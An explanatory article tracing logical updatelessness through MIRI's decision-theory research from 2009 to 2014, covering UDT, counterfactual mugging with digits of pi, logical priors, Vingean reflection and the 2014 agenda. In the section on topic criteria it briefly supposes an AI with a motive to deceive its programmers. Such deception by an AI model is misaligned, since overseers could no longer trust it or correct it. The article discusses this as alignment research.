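# Logical updatelessness in MIRI's research agendas, from 2014 to Embedded Agency

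## Choosing policies, reasoning about unknown mathematics and trusting successors

Logical updatelessness is an open problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An updateless agent chooses a plan in advance for everything it might observe, then follows that plan whatever it sees. Theorists can describe such an agent precisely when it learns ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed, but nobody has a satisfactory description of one that learns facts by calculating, such as a digit of pi. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of what is hard about designing agents that are part of the world they act on, lists this among the field's major open problems.

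Both wrote as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which in these years studied the risk that AI systems much more capable than people might not do what their makers intend. MIRI's researchers studied idealised agents because nobody knew what such systems would look like. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), the institute's research agenda, argued that good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to trust a system that may find strategies its makers never imagined, and that one also needs an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve. It drew a comparison with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No machine can build the whole tree, but without having it in mind it would be hard to say why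 any chess shortcut ought to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had used the same comparison when announcing an earlier paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), and admitted in the announcement that nobody can be certain the case of self-modifying AI is analogous. The agents in this literature therefore often have unlimited computing power and play against beings who predict them perfectly, although nobody proposes to build either.

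### Policies and a coin toss

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. With two actions and three possible observations there are 2³ = 8 policies, and with twenty observations there are more than a million. In most accounts of rational choice, the agent doesn't choose a policy. It revises its probabilities after each observation, then takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

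Updateless decision theory (UDT) reverses the order. The programmer Wei Dai proposed it on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent that follows UDT acts on the policy that looks best from its prior, which is the set of probabilities it held before observing anything, and it goes on doing so whatever it has since observed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule as a single score for each policy f:

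EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all histories E

Here E is one way events could run, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values it. The agent computes the score once for every policy, without consulting any observation, and keeps the highest scorer, f\*. When it later observes X it only has to look up f\*(X). (Dai's first version scored the possible answers to the one input the agent had received. He moved to scoring whole policies in 2010, a change that makes no difference to the game described next.)

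The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being who predicts people without error, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the player for $100. On heads, Omega gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid on tails. The player first hears of the game after the coin has come up tails, when Omega asks for the money.

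Seen from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. Seen from after the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. An agent that updates has by then set the probability of heads to zero, so it compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. Had it known about the game in advance, it could have tied its own hands. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the player forfeits $1,000 for refusing Omega. But the player learns of the game too late for that, and only the player's way of deciding is left to determine what Omega predicts.

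Dai analyzed the same game as a short program. The agent starts with $100. One branch of the program calls the agent's decision procedure, and the other calls Omega's prediction of that procedure. A payer finishes with either $0 or $10,100, which averages $5,050, while a refuser finishes with $100 in both branches, so the advantage of paying is again $4,950. The agent still considers the branch it isn't in, because its answer in one branch also determines what Omega predicts in the other. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Paying costs $50 on average, and raising the chance that Omega predicts payment by one percentage point is worth 0.5 × $10,000 × 0.01 = $50, so paying is better whenever it raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

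The result depends on the prior. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent initially expects to meet this being with probability p, and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that follows UDT uses its original p even after it meets Omega. This is strange by ordinary standards, and it makes the source of the prior very important.

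Nesov left open whether handing over the $100 counts as winning. The argument for building an agent that pays that mattered most to MIRI concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. An updating agent that hears about the game before the toss can see that it will refuse on tails, and that an agent built to pay would do better by $4,950 on average. If it can edit its own code, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *updateless decision theory*, the two most common decision theories both have this defect. These are causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it would be evidence for. The entry adds that self-modification is itself risky, so a designer would rather not give an AI system a standing motive for it.

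Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, when choosing how to build a successor or change its own code, it builds only successors that think as it does in that respect. Approving of its own copies is not enough. An agent that accepts any plan that meets a fixed threshold will approve of another such agent, but it is not reflectively stable in this respect because it may also approve of an agent that always seeks the best plan, expecting that agent to meet the threshold too. In counterfactual mugging, an agent following UDT gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it already does what its earlier self would have chosen for it.

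### Knowing a program without knowing its output

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent can work out what each policy would lead to. Ordinary probability theory builds in that assumption. Every logical truth has probability 1, and a statement is never more probable than anything that follows from it. An agent that obeys these rules is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

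The assumption does real work. Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for learning from evidence, is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

and to use it one needs P(e | h), the probability that hypothesis h gives to evidence e. If h says that the world runs a certain program, then finding P(e | h) means knowing what the program outputs. An agent that can't run the program to the end doesn't know how much credit h deserves when e turns up.

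Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. A complicated machine inside drops the ball into one of the two outputs. A person may be unsure where the ball will come out because they don't know which machine is in the box, and probability theory handles that well. They may also have the complete blueprint and still not know, because tracing the ball's path is too much work. Probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty, because it treats anyone who knows the machine as also knowing the exit.

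The second kind is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A pure example is a ten-line program that prints whether a very distant digit of pi is odd or even. A person can understand every line and still have no better estimate than one half for either output. The rules of probability allow only 0 or 1. One half is still a sensible estimate, though anyone who has done the calculation can win money from a person who bets on it.

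Almost any reasoning about the effects of a plan, or about what a piece of software will do, is of this kind, so a decision theory can't easily do without an account of it. Dai knew that his proposal lacked one. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first post on UDT, he called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumed for the time being that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies the agent's probabilities.

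### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent that can improve itself or build a better agent faces a related difficulty, because it must decide whether to switch on a successor that will think of things it can't. If the agent could compute every move the successor would make, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a more intelligent being will do. Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself without being able to work out what it will do.

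People do this in ordinary cases. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its exact moves. The explanatory article *Vingean reflection* describes how they reasoned about the way the machine searched the game tree and reached a well-founded belief that it was trying to win. Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a later self.

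Formal decision theory has trouble representing trust in a successor whose exact actions are unknown. For a logically omniscient agent, believing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing the exact policy that self will follow. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares raised this problem with expected utility maximisation in the paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, and instead studied agents that rely on formal proofs about their successors. They did not expect real systems to act on proofs alone, but proof was the best model they had of abstract reasoning about another mind.

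The proof-based approach runs into what MIRI's researchers call the Löbian obstacle. An agent would like to argue that its successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's conclusions are therefore true. Löb's theorem (1955) says that if a formal system of the usual kind proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it must also prove P. A system that proved this for every P would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent of this sort can fully trust only a successor whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own, which is the opposite of what a self-improving agent needs. They also found partial ways around the obstacle, and logicians have kept looking for others, such as the modified logics of knowledge and belief in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective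 Agents* (2024).

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Now suppose Omega replaces the coin toss with a logical coin, a mathematical fact the player doesn't yet know. Omega picks a distant digit of pi that the player has never calculated. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid had it been odd. The player gives each case a probability of one half, so the expected gain from being someone who pays is $4,950, as before. Then the player computes the digit and finds that it is odd. A coin that fell tails might have fallen heads, but an even digit in that position would contradict arithmetic, so the case in which Omega pays could never have happened. Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy for responding to the results of computations without first updating on those results, and the problem is to say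 exactly how an agent could do that. Whether the player should pay in this version is disputed.

The prior is easy to set for the physical coin. Heads and tails are both consistent with everything the agent knows, and further thinking leaves each probability at one half. The agent can already be as good at mathematics when it sets the prior as it will ever be, since it lacks only the observation. It can therefore score both policies at the outset, and its later selves need only look up the answer.

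The probability that the digit is odd stays at one half only until someone computes the digit. Suppose that this takes an hour, and that a second of computing isn't enough. An agent that fixes its prior after one second values the paying policy at $4,950, while an agent that waits the hour and finds an odd digit values the same policy at −$100. The second agent has updated on the answer before choosing its policy, which an updateless agent was supposed to avoid. Probability theory doesn't determine when the prior should be fixed, since by its rules the agent knew the digit all along.

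Stopping as early as possible would not clearly solve the problem, because after one second the agent has worked out hardly any of the mathematics it needs to predict each policy's consequences. This hardly matters in Omega's simple game, but in a realistic problem the agent could permanently commit to a policy it chose knowing almost nothing.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why a single prior covering all of mathematics is hard to find. No computable probability assignment is consistent with all the consequences of a reasonably rich mathematical theory. An agent can start from an inconsistent assignment and correct it with each new proof, but its beliefs then generally fluctuate instead of settling. MIRI's later algorithm, the logical inductor, assigns better-behaved probabilities that improve day by day, but which day's probabilities should serve as the prior remains an open question.

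UDT also requires the earlier self to foresee every situation the later self might be in. With a coin flip, there are only two. But an agent that learns by calculating will find proofs and ideas that its earlier self could not have described, so the earlier self could not have chosen a response to each one in advance. It would have to leave some choices to a later self that knows more mathematics, and it would need a reason to trust that later self without predicting what it will do, which is the problem of Vingean reflection.

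## Thought experiments from 2009 to 2013: a digit of pi in place of a coin

The logical version of counterfactual mugging was circulating about five years before MIRI wrote its 2014 agenda, though nobody yet called the difficulty logical updatelessness. That phrase comes from a later post, *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, and *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016) uses the near-equivalent "logically updateless decision theory". Digits of pi had come up even earlier, when Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, answered a puzzle Dai had posted to a mailing list about how to guess a digit too distant to calculate. That puzzle was only about what to believe. By 2009 the question was what an agent should do when it can't calculate a digit today but will be able to tomorrow.

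### An argument for trusting one's own calculation

Dai's *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher* (2009) is a post on what UDT implies for reasoning about one's own existence. In September 2009, its readers debated whether to care about any world except the actual one. Counterfactual mugging was raised as a reason to care, and the discussion moved to the version that uses a digit of pi in place of a coin. One participant held that an updateless agent doesn't update on its own computations either, but another saw no reason why it shouldn't update on them.

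Say that the payoffs are as before, with Omega asking for money on an even digit and rewarding payers on an odd one. The player can't calculate the digit yet but will be able to by the time Omega arrives. The case for updating then runs as follows:

1. If the digit is even, the player's later self calculates this, refuses, and keeps the $100.
2. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts the later self by simulating it. The simulated self also calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, and hands over the money. Omega therefore pays the real player $10,000.
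3. So an agent that pays only after calculating an odd digit does well whichever way the digit falls, and it has no reason to ignore its own calculation.

With each parity at one half, this policy is worth $5,000 on average, which is $50 more than always paying.

Nesov rejected the second premise. He turned his reply into a separate post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), in which Omega works out what the player would do if the digit were even, whatever the digit really is. His example is the 10,001st decimal digit of pi, which is 5. A player who accepts the argument above is running something like this:

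`if Is_Odd(Pi(10001)) then Give("$100")`

Run as it stands, the program pays. But Omega wants to know about an even digit, so before running the program it replaces the test, which would come out true, with the value false:

`if false then Give("$100")`

On this reading, the edited program gives nothing, so Omega keeps the $10,000 and the clever policy earns nothing. Nesov concluded that the game is essentially the same as with a physical coin, and that an AI acting on human preferences should pay. He was less sure whether humans should, and said he had changed his mind a couple of times.

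The average winnings under each reading of Omega's prediction are:

| Player's policy | Omega runs the player's program unchanged | Omega edits the program so that the digit tests as even |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after calculating an odd digit | $5,000 | $0 |

The two sides accept the same odds and payoffs and disagree only about what Omega runs, but the ranking of the policies depends on that.

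Omega's edit may not be well defined. Nesov defended it by imagining that Omega picks the position of the digit at random. Omega might have picked position 10,000, where the digit is 8, instead of 10,001, where it is 5. "If the digit had been even" can then mean "if Omega had picked the other position", and no arithmetic has to be false. This reading is not available if the position is fixed. The agent also may not store the parity in any one labelled place, since the test could be hidden in obfuscated machine code. Nesov answered that the wording of the problem determines which part of the agent is about the digit, and therefore what Omega has to change.

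One commenter asked Nesov what would happen if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit, since Omega would then have to work out what someone would do if 0 were odd. According to another comment, such questions have no objective answer, because what Omega computes depends on the details of its code. An agent that knew the code would rewrite itself into whatever form Omega happened to reward, so if games like this count, no way of deciding is reflectively stable. Nesov granted that the parity of 0 is connected to far more of what an agent knows than a distant digit is, and that the edit would be harder, but he thought the difference was one of degree.

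Dai offered a different interpretation in the same discussion. In his first version of UDT, the agent knew its own source code with certainty. An agent facing Nesov's Omega can't be certain of its code, because it might be the edited copy. When its test comes out "even", either the digit is even or Omega has tampered with the test, and the agent can't tell which. It should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. This argument reaches Nesov's result without assuming that arithmetic could have been different. Demski (2016), in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, reported a similar argument from Garrabrant and wondered how much its force depends on the details of Omega's computation. Judging by the table, it depends on them heavily.

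### A bargain over paperclips and staples

On 21 March 2012 Dai posted *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which involves a second agent. The player is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only paperclips. Omega says it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it has created a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the player in charge. If the digit had been even, Omega would have created a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put a staple maximiser in charge. The player checks the digit and gets the same answer. The staple maximiser then asks the player to hand over control.

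Its first premise is that, before either of them knew the digit, both would have signed a deal to give each other control. The deal offers the player an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰, so it is ten billion times better in expectation. The second premise is that an agent should act as though it had made any deal it would have made in ignorance. The conclusion is that the player should give up the universe and get no paperclips.

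Dai thought both answers were awkward. If the staple maximiser is right, it is unclear how much knowledge the player has to set aside, since agents who didn't know the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2, could also strike a deal. If the staple maximiser is wrong, perhaps the player shouldn't agree to the exchange even before it knows the digit, which looks like turning down an excellent bet. Dai also gave a more practical case, in which two people are building an AI together. They could agree now on a weighted average of their goals, though the weights will probably look wrong once they understand what the AI can do. They could instead program in both sets of goals and let the AI set the weights later by a formal bargaining rule, or they could bargain while pretending to know even less than they do.

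One respondent defended keeping everything, arguing that both AIs can calculate the digit and use it to coordinate, and that the staple maximiser has nothing to offer in the only possible world. The counterargument supposed that Omega had described the set-up before the player could calculate the digit, and had let the player replace itself with an AI that would later hand over control. At that time, the player would judge the replacement the better choice. The respondent changed position more than once and finally admitted to being confused, troubled that learning the digit makes the prospects worse whichever way it comes out. An AI that knows it has won can only take its 10¹⁰, and one that knows it has lost has nothing to bargain with, so neither can get the 10²⁰. In ordinary decision problems for a single agent, by contrast, free information never lowers expected value.

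### Writing a program that will know more

A week later Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, went back from two agents to one. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (28 March 2012), which he introduced as speculative and probably confused, he treated Dai's problem as a variant of counterfactual mugging. With a step he had spelled out in a comment under Dai's post, the argument is:

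1. A good decision theory does whatever it would have committed itself to doing in advance.
2. Committing in advance can be modelled as writing a successor. An AI that can't calculate the digit writes a program P, which will be able to, and P plays Omega's game on the AI's behalf.
3. For this game P needs a single instruction: whether to pay if asked.
4. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
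5. An AI that assigns probabilities to digits of pi, and gives each parity one half, will accept.
6. So P should pay even after it has calculated that the digit is even, and by the first premise an AI that plays the game itself should do the same.

If that is right, the AI needs a logical prior, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked out which are true, and it must keep that prior forever. Slepnev described the prior as a measure of how much the AI's creator cares about each logically possible or impossible world. The AI would keep accepting bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where the digit is odd, even after an odd digit had become as absurd to it as 2 + 2 = 5. Slepnev found this conclusion startling and asked for a way to avoid it.

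Some readers doubted the first premise. One noted that no strategy is best in every conceivable universe, because a universe could punish agents for making commitments. The third premise attracted more discussion. A commenter under Dai's post objected that P could be written to calculate the digit and act on the result, which would take more than one instruction. Slepnev briefly agreed that this defeated the argument, then withdrew the concession. Another commenter, Tyrrell, had pointed out that Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so the request itself reveals the parity and P has nothing further to condition on.

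Tyrrell's point depends on how Omega predicts. Suppose Omega runs P unchanged, as in the 2009 case for updating. If the digit is odd, the simulated P receives the request for money and calculates an odd digit. If the digit is even, the real P receives the same request and calculates an even one. Because the calculated digits differ, P's author can write a separate instruction for each case. The best program pays on odd and refuses on even, which is worth $5,000. The earlier self would choose that program and the later self would willingly carry it out, so they don't conflict. Slepnev's conclusion follows only if Omega's prediction in the odd case matches what P does when it really finds an even digit.

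A commenter under Slepnev's post made the related complaint that the game is not well defined, because if the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the player would have done after verifying that it was even. Slepnev accepted this, and then adopted a rule that might supply the missing fact. Anything can be proved from a false premise, so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" both have proofs. A proof based on the agent's program may be quite short, while one that relies on the premise being false requires calculating the millionth digit first. Under the rule, Omega should believe whichever statement has the much shorter proof. Someone asked why an agent should suffer if the digit happened to have a very short proof. The reply was that a fact counts as a logical coin only if it is harder to establish than simple statements about the agent,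 since the agent would have worked out anything easier before it made any commitment.

Another comment attributed the problem to UDT itself. The agent usually has a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an observation such as a coin landing tails only tells it where in the collection it is, so the value of each policy stays the same. A calculation changes the collection by showing that some of the worlds don't exist, so the value of the whole policy depends on which branch of it the agent has reached. UDT has no rule for weighing the values calculated from different branches against each other. The commenter leaned towards not paying.

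How much ignorance the AI should preserve was also unsettled. One suggestion under Dai's post was to preserve whatever ignorance its programmers had when they fixed its decision procedure. They know the first digit of pi but not the millionth, so the AI may treat only the millionth as uncertain. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding what kind of AI to write, but it is much less helpful to someone who already knows the digit and wonders what to do. A comment under Slepnev's post said that Dai was asking the second question, and that it was the harder one.

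### The September 2013 workshop

Slepnev took the problem to a MIRI workshop in September 2013 and published *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* on the 15th of that month. He credited most of the ideas to himself and the researcher Paul Christiano, who were building on Dai's work. He restated the difficulty with two agents. A "stupid" agent, which can't calculate the logical coin, should agree to pay, while a "smart" agent, to which the coin is as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. But a stupid agent writing a smart one would make it pay, so a smart agent that refuses isn't doing what its creator would have wanted.

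He wanted a decision theory that would pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit when someone offered a plain bet on it. Forbidding the agent to do arithmetic would prevent it from calculating the digit for the bet. The group looked for a logical prior that would cover theories whose inconsistency the agent's creators had not yet discovered.

The workshop participants started from a construction by Fallenstein and Christiano that builds a random consistent theory one axiom at a time. When the theory so far doesn't settle a statement, the procedure adds either the statement or its negation at random. The participants replaced consistency with local consistency, meaning that there is no short proof of a contradiction, so that a false claim about a distant digit could survive. The procedure can then get stuck, because adding a statement and adding its negation may both make a locally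 consistent theory locally inconsistent. The two short refutations combine into a refutation of the original theory, but the combined proof can be too long to count as short. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards might have left them oscillating, and the group dropped the idea.

Next they gave each complete theory a quality between 0 and 1, the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A statement's quality was that of the best theory containing it. They then defined A as counterfactually implying B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone. This definition fails on a standard example. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. Adding either the statement that it is consistent or the negation of that statement gives a consistent theory, so both have quality 1. By the definition, Peano arithmetic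 therefore counterfactually implies both its own consistency and its own inconsistency. Omega needs a definite answer about what the agent would have done, and a rule like this may not give one.

The attempt that seemed to work used the lengths of proofs. Let A be the agent's program, which returns an action, and U a program for the world, which contains the agent and returns a utility. Generate proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and throw away the invalid ones. Then

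P(U = u | A = a) is the probability that a random valid proof shows "if A = a, then U = u", given that it shows "if A = a, then U = v" for some value v.

For each action, these probabilities add up to 1, and for the action the agent actually takes, the true utility gets all the probability. A spurious proof works by simulating the whole agent, showing that it doesn't take the action, and then deriving an absurdity from that. Such proofs tend to be long, so they carry little weight.

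One can apply the same recipe to an inconsistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi, and take a weighted mixture of a theory in which the digit is even and another in which it is odd. With this mixture alone, the agent accepts a simple bet on the digit at even odds without calculating it. Slepnev fixed this with an idea from Dai's "UDT2", in which the agent chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an action directly. Suppose a bet pays $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and costs $100 for a mistake. A program that guesses is worth $0. A program that calculates the digit and then answers wins in both theories, so it is worth $100 and the agent runs it. In the mugging, the agent runs a program that hands over the money.

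Slepnev named the result UDT1.5 to avoid using up a version number on something that might turn out to be wrong. He said that it solves the problem of the stupid and smart agents "given a suitable prior", but the notes don't work out which theories to include or how to weight them. The thought experiments don't help with those choices, because each assumes the only probability it needs. If a single digit has probability one half and Omega's prediction doesn't depend on the digit's true value, an agent that hasn't calculated the digit will want something different from its successor that has. Benson-Tilsen later described the conflict in nearly those terms in *Open problem*, as a difference in goals between the ignorant agent and the knowing one.

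A working agent would need probabilities for every other statement it might calculate, and the story of Omega gives no reason to think that a usable set exists. In 2016, Demski restated the conflict as "dumb" agents not wanting to become "smart" ones. It was not clear to him that the workshop's prior had the properties he wanted. He wrote that a prior over impossible worlds must contain some nonsense, but that it can't just give every statement a probability of one half, because an agent whose beliefs had no more structure than that would not get reasonable results.

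## The 2014 agenda and its supporting reports: three separate topics

The September 2013 workshop produced a decision procedure that would work if someone supplied a suitable logical prior. In MIRI's December 2014 research agenda, the procedure and the prior belong to different topics. Soares and Fallenstein built the agenda around three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its makers correct their mistakes. They thought the first challenge offered the most problems that researchers could start on immediately. Under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", they gave it four of the agenda's six topics: realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection.

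Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection have two named technical problems each:

| Topic | Named problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What way of reasoning about actions an agent might take always identifies the best one? |
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals | If a deterministic decision procedure chose differently from how it really chooses, what would follow for other algorithms? |
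| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited powers of deduction approximate a probability distribution over complete theories of logic? |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical priors | Which prior probabilities for logical sentences are satisfactory, and possible for such a reasoner to approximate? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a smarter agent without working out all its actions beforehand? |
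| Vingean reflection | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent have very high confidence in agents that reason much as it does, without paradoxes of self-reference? |

The decision theory problems arise because a deterministic agent will take exactly one action, but to choose it, the agent has to compare it with actions it won't take. Supposing that the agent takes one of those other actions contradicts the agent's own program. A supposition that contradicts logic like this is a logical counterfactual.

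Logical updatelessness is not in the table. The phrase does not appear in the agenda, and none of the agenda's problems is about how an agent should choose a policy for responding to results it has not yet calculated.

Soares and Fallenstein saw the topics as connected. They wrote that a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning, which is part of the decision theory topic, seems to require a theory of logical uncertainty. They also treated Vingean reflection as an especially hard test of reasoning under logical uncertainty. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war can come up with strategies that nobody foresaw. In a footnote they conceded that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They kept Vingean reflection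 as a separate topic because human reasoning is fallible and so much depends on this case, and they hoped that work on successors would show what kind of logically uncertain reasoning an agent needs.

They drew no such link between decision theory and Vingean reflection. Slepnev's 2012 argument had needed both, since it was about an AI deciding how a more capable program should act after calculating a digit. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the algorithm that made the choice called the "mathematical intuition subroutine" itself. The agenda separates these tasks, assigning the choice to decision theory and the subroutine's job to logical uncertainty. Neither topic includes the question of how to choose using probabilities that change during a calculation, although it concerns both.

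### Four criteria for a topic

Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to choose topics. One was that a topic be tractable, meaning that it contained concrete open problems on which researchers could make progress immediately. Another was that it be uncrowded. They called program verification absolutely crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it.

The research also had to focus on tools for building aligned systems in particular. MIRI expected readers to object that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research, and agreed that progress would help people design intelligent systems of every kind. But MIRI thought that someone might build a superintelligent system from causal reasoning and poorly understood shortcuts, without any of this theory, and that such a system was unlikely to be aligned.

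Finally, a topic qualified only if people couldn't safely delegate it to machines. An AI system has an incentive to improve its own vision, so people can leave computer vision to it. But an agent with a motive to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to work out how to remove that motive. Decision theory is a less obvious case, because people could build a system that decides well enough in a restricted domain and ask it to find a better theory. Soares and Fallenstein argued that people didn't yet understand decision theory well enough to do even this with confidence.

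### Choosing a policy before the blackmail

In the supporting report on decision theory, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein looked for a formal procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it, and identifies the best action available to the agent. The procedure did not have to be one that a computer could run. One of the two ideas they took from UDT is policy selection, which the abstract called "strategy selection" when MIRI released the report on 16 December 2014.

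Their main example is counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has its source code, can predict its behavior perfectly, and owns a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

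Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus. An agent that uses policy selection compares policies instead. A policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing because the researcher doesn't target agents that would refuse, so this agent refuses. Soares and Fallenstein argued that such an agent can never do worse than one that updates, since it can always choose the policy of acting as if it had updated.

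Evidential decision theory has a similar problem. Suppose the AI gives a 0.4% chance to a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and sends a demand for $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is one and the AI would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because paying would mean there is no scandal, even though its decision has no effect on whether there is one. On average, an agent that pays loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses only 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000.

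Policy selection needs a list of the observations an agent might make, and Soares and Fallenstein assumed that this list already exists. In a footnote they set aside the question of what counts as an "observation", and near the end of the report they listed it among the questions that remain even for someone content with causal decision theory. They didn't suggest that the result of a calculation might count as an observation.

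A general statement of logical updatelessness would have fitted here. A blackmailer's message reaches the agent from outside, but the agent can calculate a digit of pi itself. If the calculated digit counts as an observation, a policy needs separate entries for odd and even digits, and the agent needs a prior that gives each some probability. If it doesn't count, the agent can use the digit when scoring policies, and it will refuse to pay in Omega's game.

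### Supposing that an algorithm returns something else

The second idea is the logical counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein introduced it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent playing an exact copy of itself assumes that the copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The agent and its copy therefore both defect, and each gets 1. The agent should instead suppose that its algorithm returns "cooperate", in which case both copies cooperate and each gets 2.

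A causal agent can't fully fix its decision-making by rewriting its own code. Suppose it can rewrite itself before someone copies it, and each copy can do so again before the game. Before the copying, the agent sees that a cooperative program will get a payoff of 2, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. If it misses this chance, it refuses the same change afterwards, because it now treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same throughout. Soares and Fallenstein used the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals, and showed that a causal agent's target shifts over time. If the agent rewrites itself to prevent the shift, it will do well in games that begin later and badly in those that have already begun.

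A researcher who stole a copy of the agent's source code could exploit this through blackmail. In this scenario, called retro blackmail, the researcher uses the original code to predict the AI, which may rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it. A causal agent sees no benefit in binding itself to refuse, since it thinks its choice won't affect what the researcher's copy does. If it is certain that the copy would leave itself unchanged, it would even pay $49 million to avoid binding itself, because it expects to be blackmailed anyway and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

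Slepnev's "stupid" and "smart" agents from 2013 disagree in much the same way, except that a calculation separates the earlier agent from the later one. In the 2014 report, the two are separated by an event, such as a theft or the making of a copy.

Soares and Fallenstein described two attempts to make logical counterfactuals precise, which they also presented in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The first represents the agent's algorithm as a node in a diagram of the world and changes the value of that node. This requires finding every copy of the algorithm, including those in other programming languages, and deciding how to treat an opponent that matches the agent's action only 80% of the time. Nobody knew how to draw such a diagram for an arbitrary environment.

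The second attempt, proof-based UDT, avoids the diagram by treating the whole environment as a program. Let A() be the agent's program, which returns a policy, and E() the environment's program, which contains the agent and returns an outcome. The algorithm works like this:

1. Take the possible outcomes one by one, from best to worst.
2. For each outcome o, go through the available policies.
3. For each policy π, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = π, then E() = o".
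4. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof. If the search finds none at all, return whichever policy comes first in alphabetical order.

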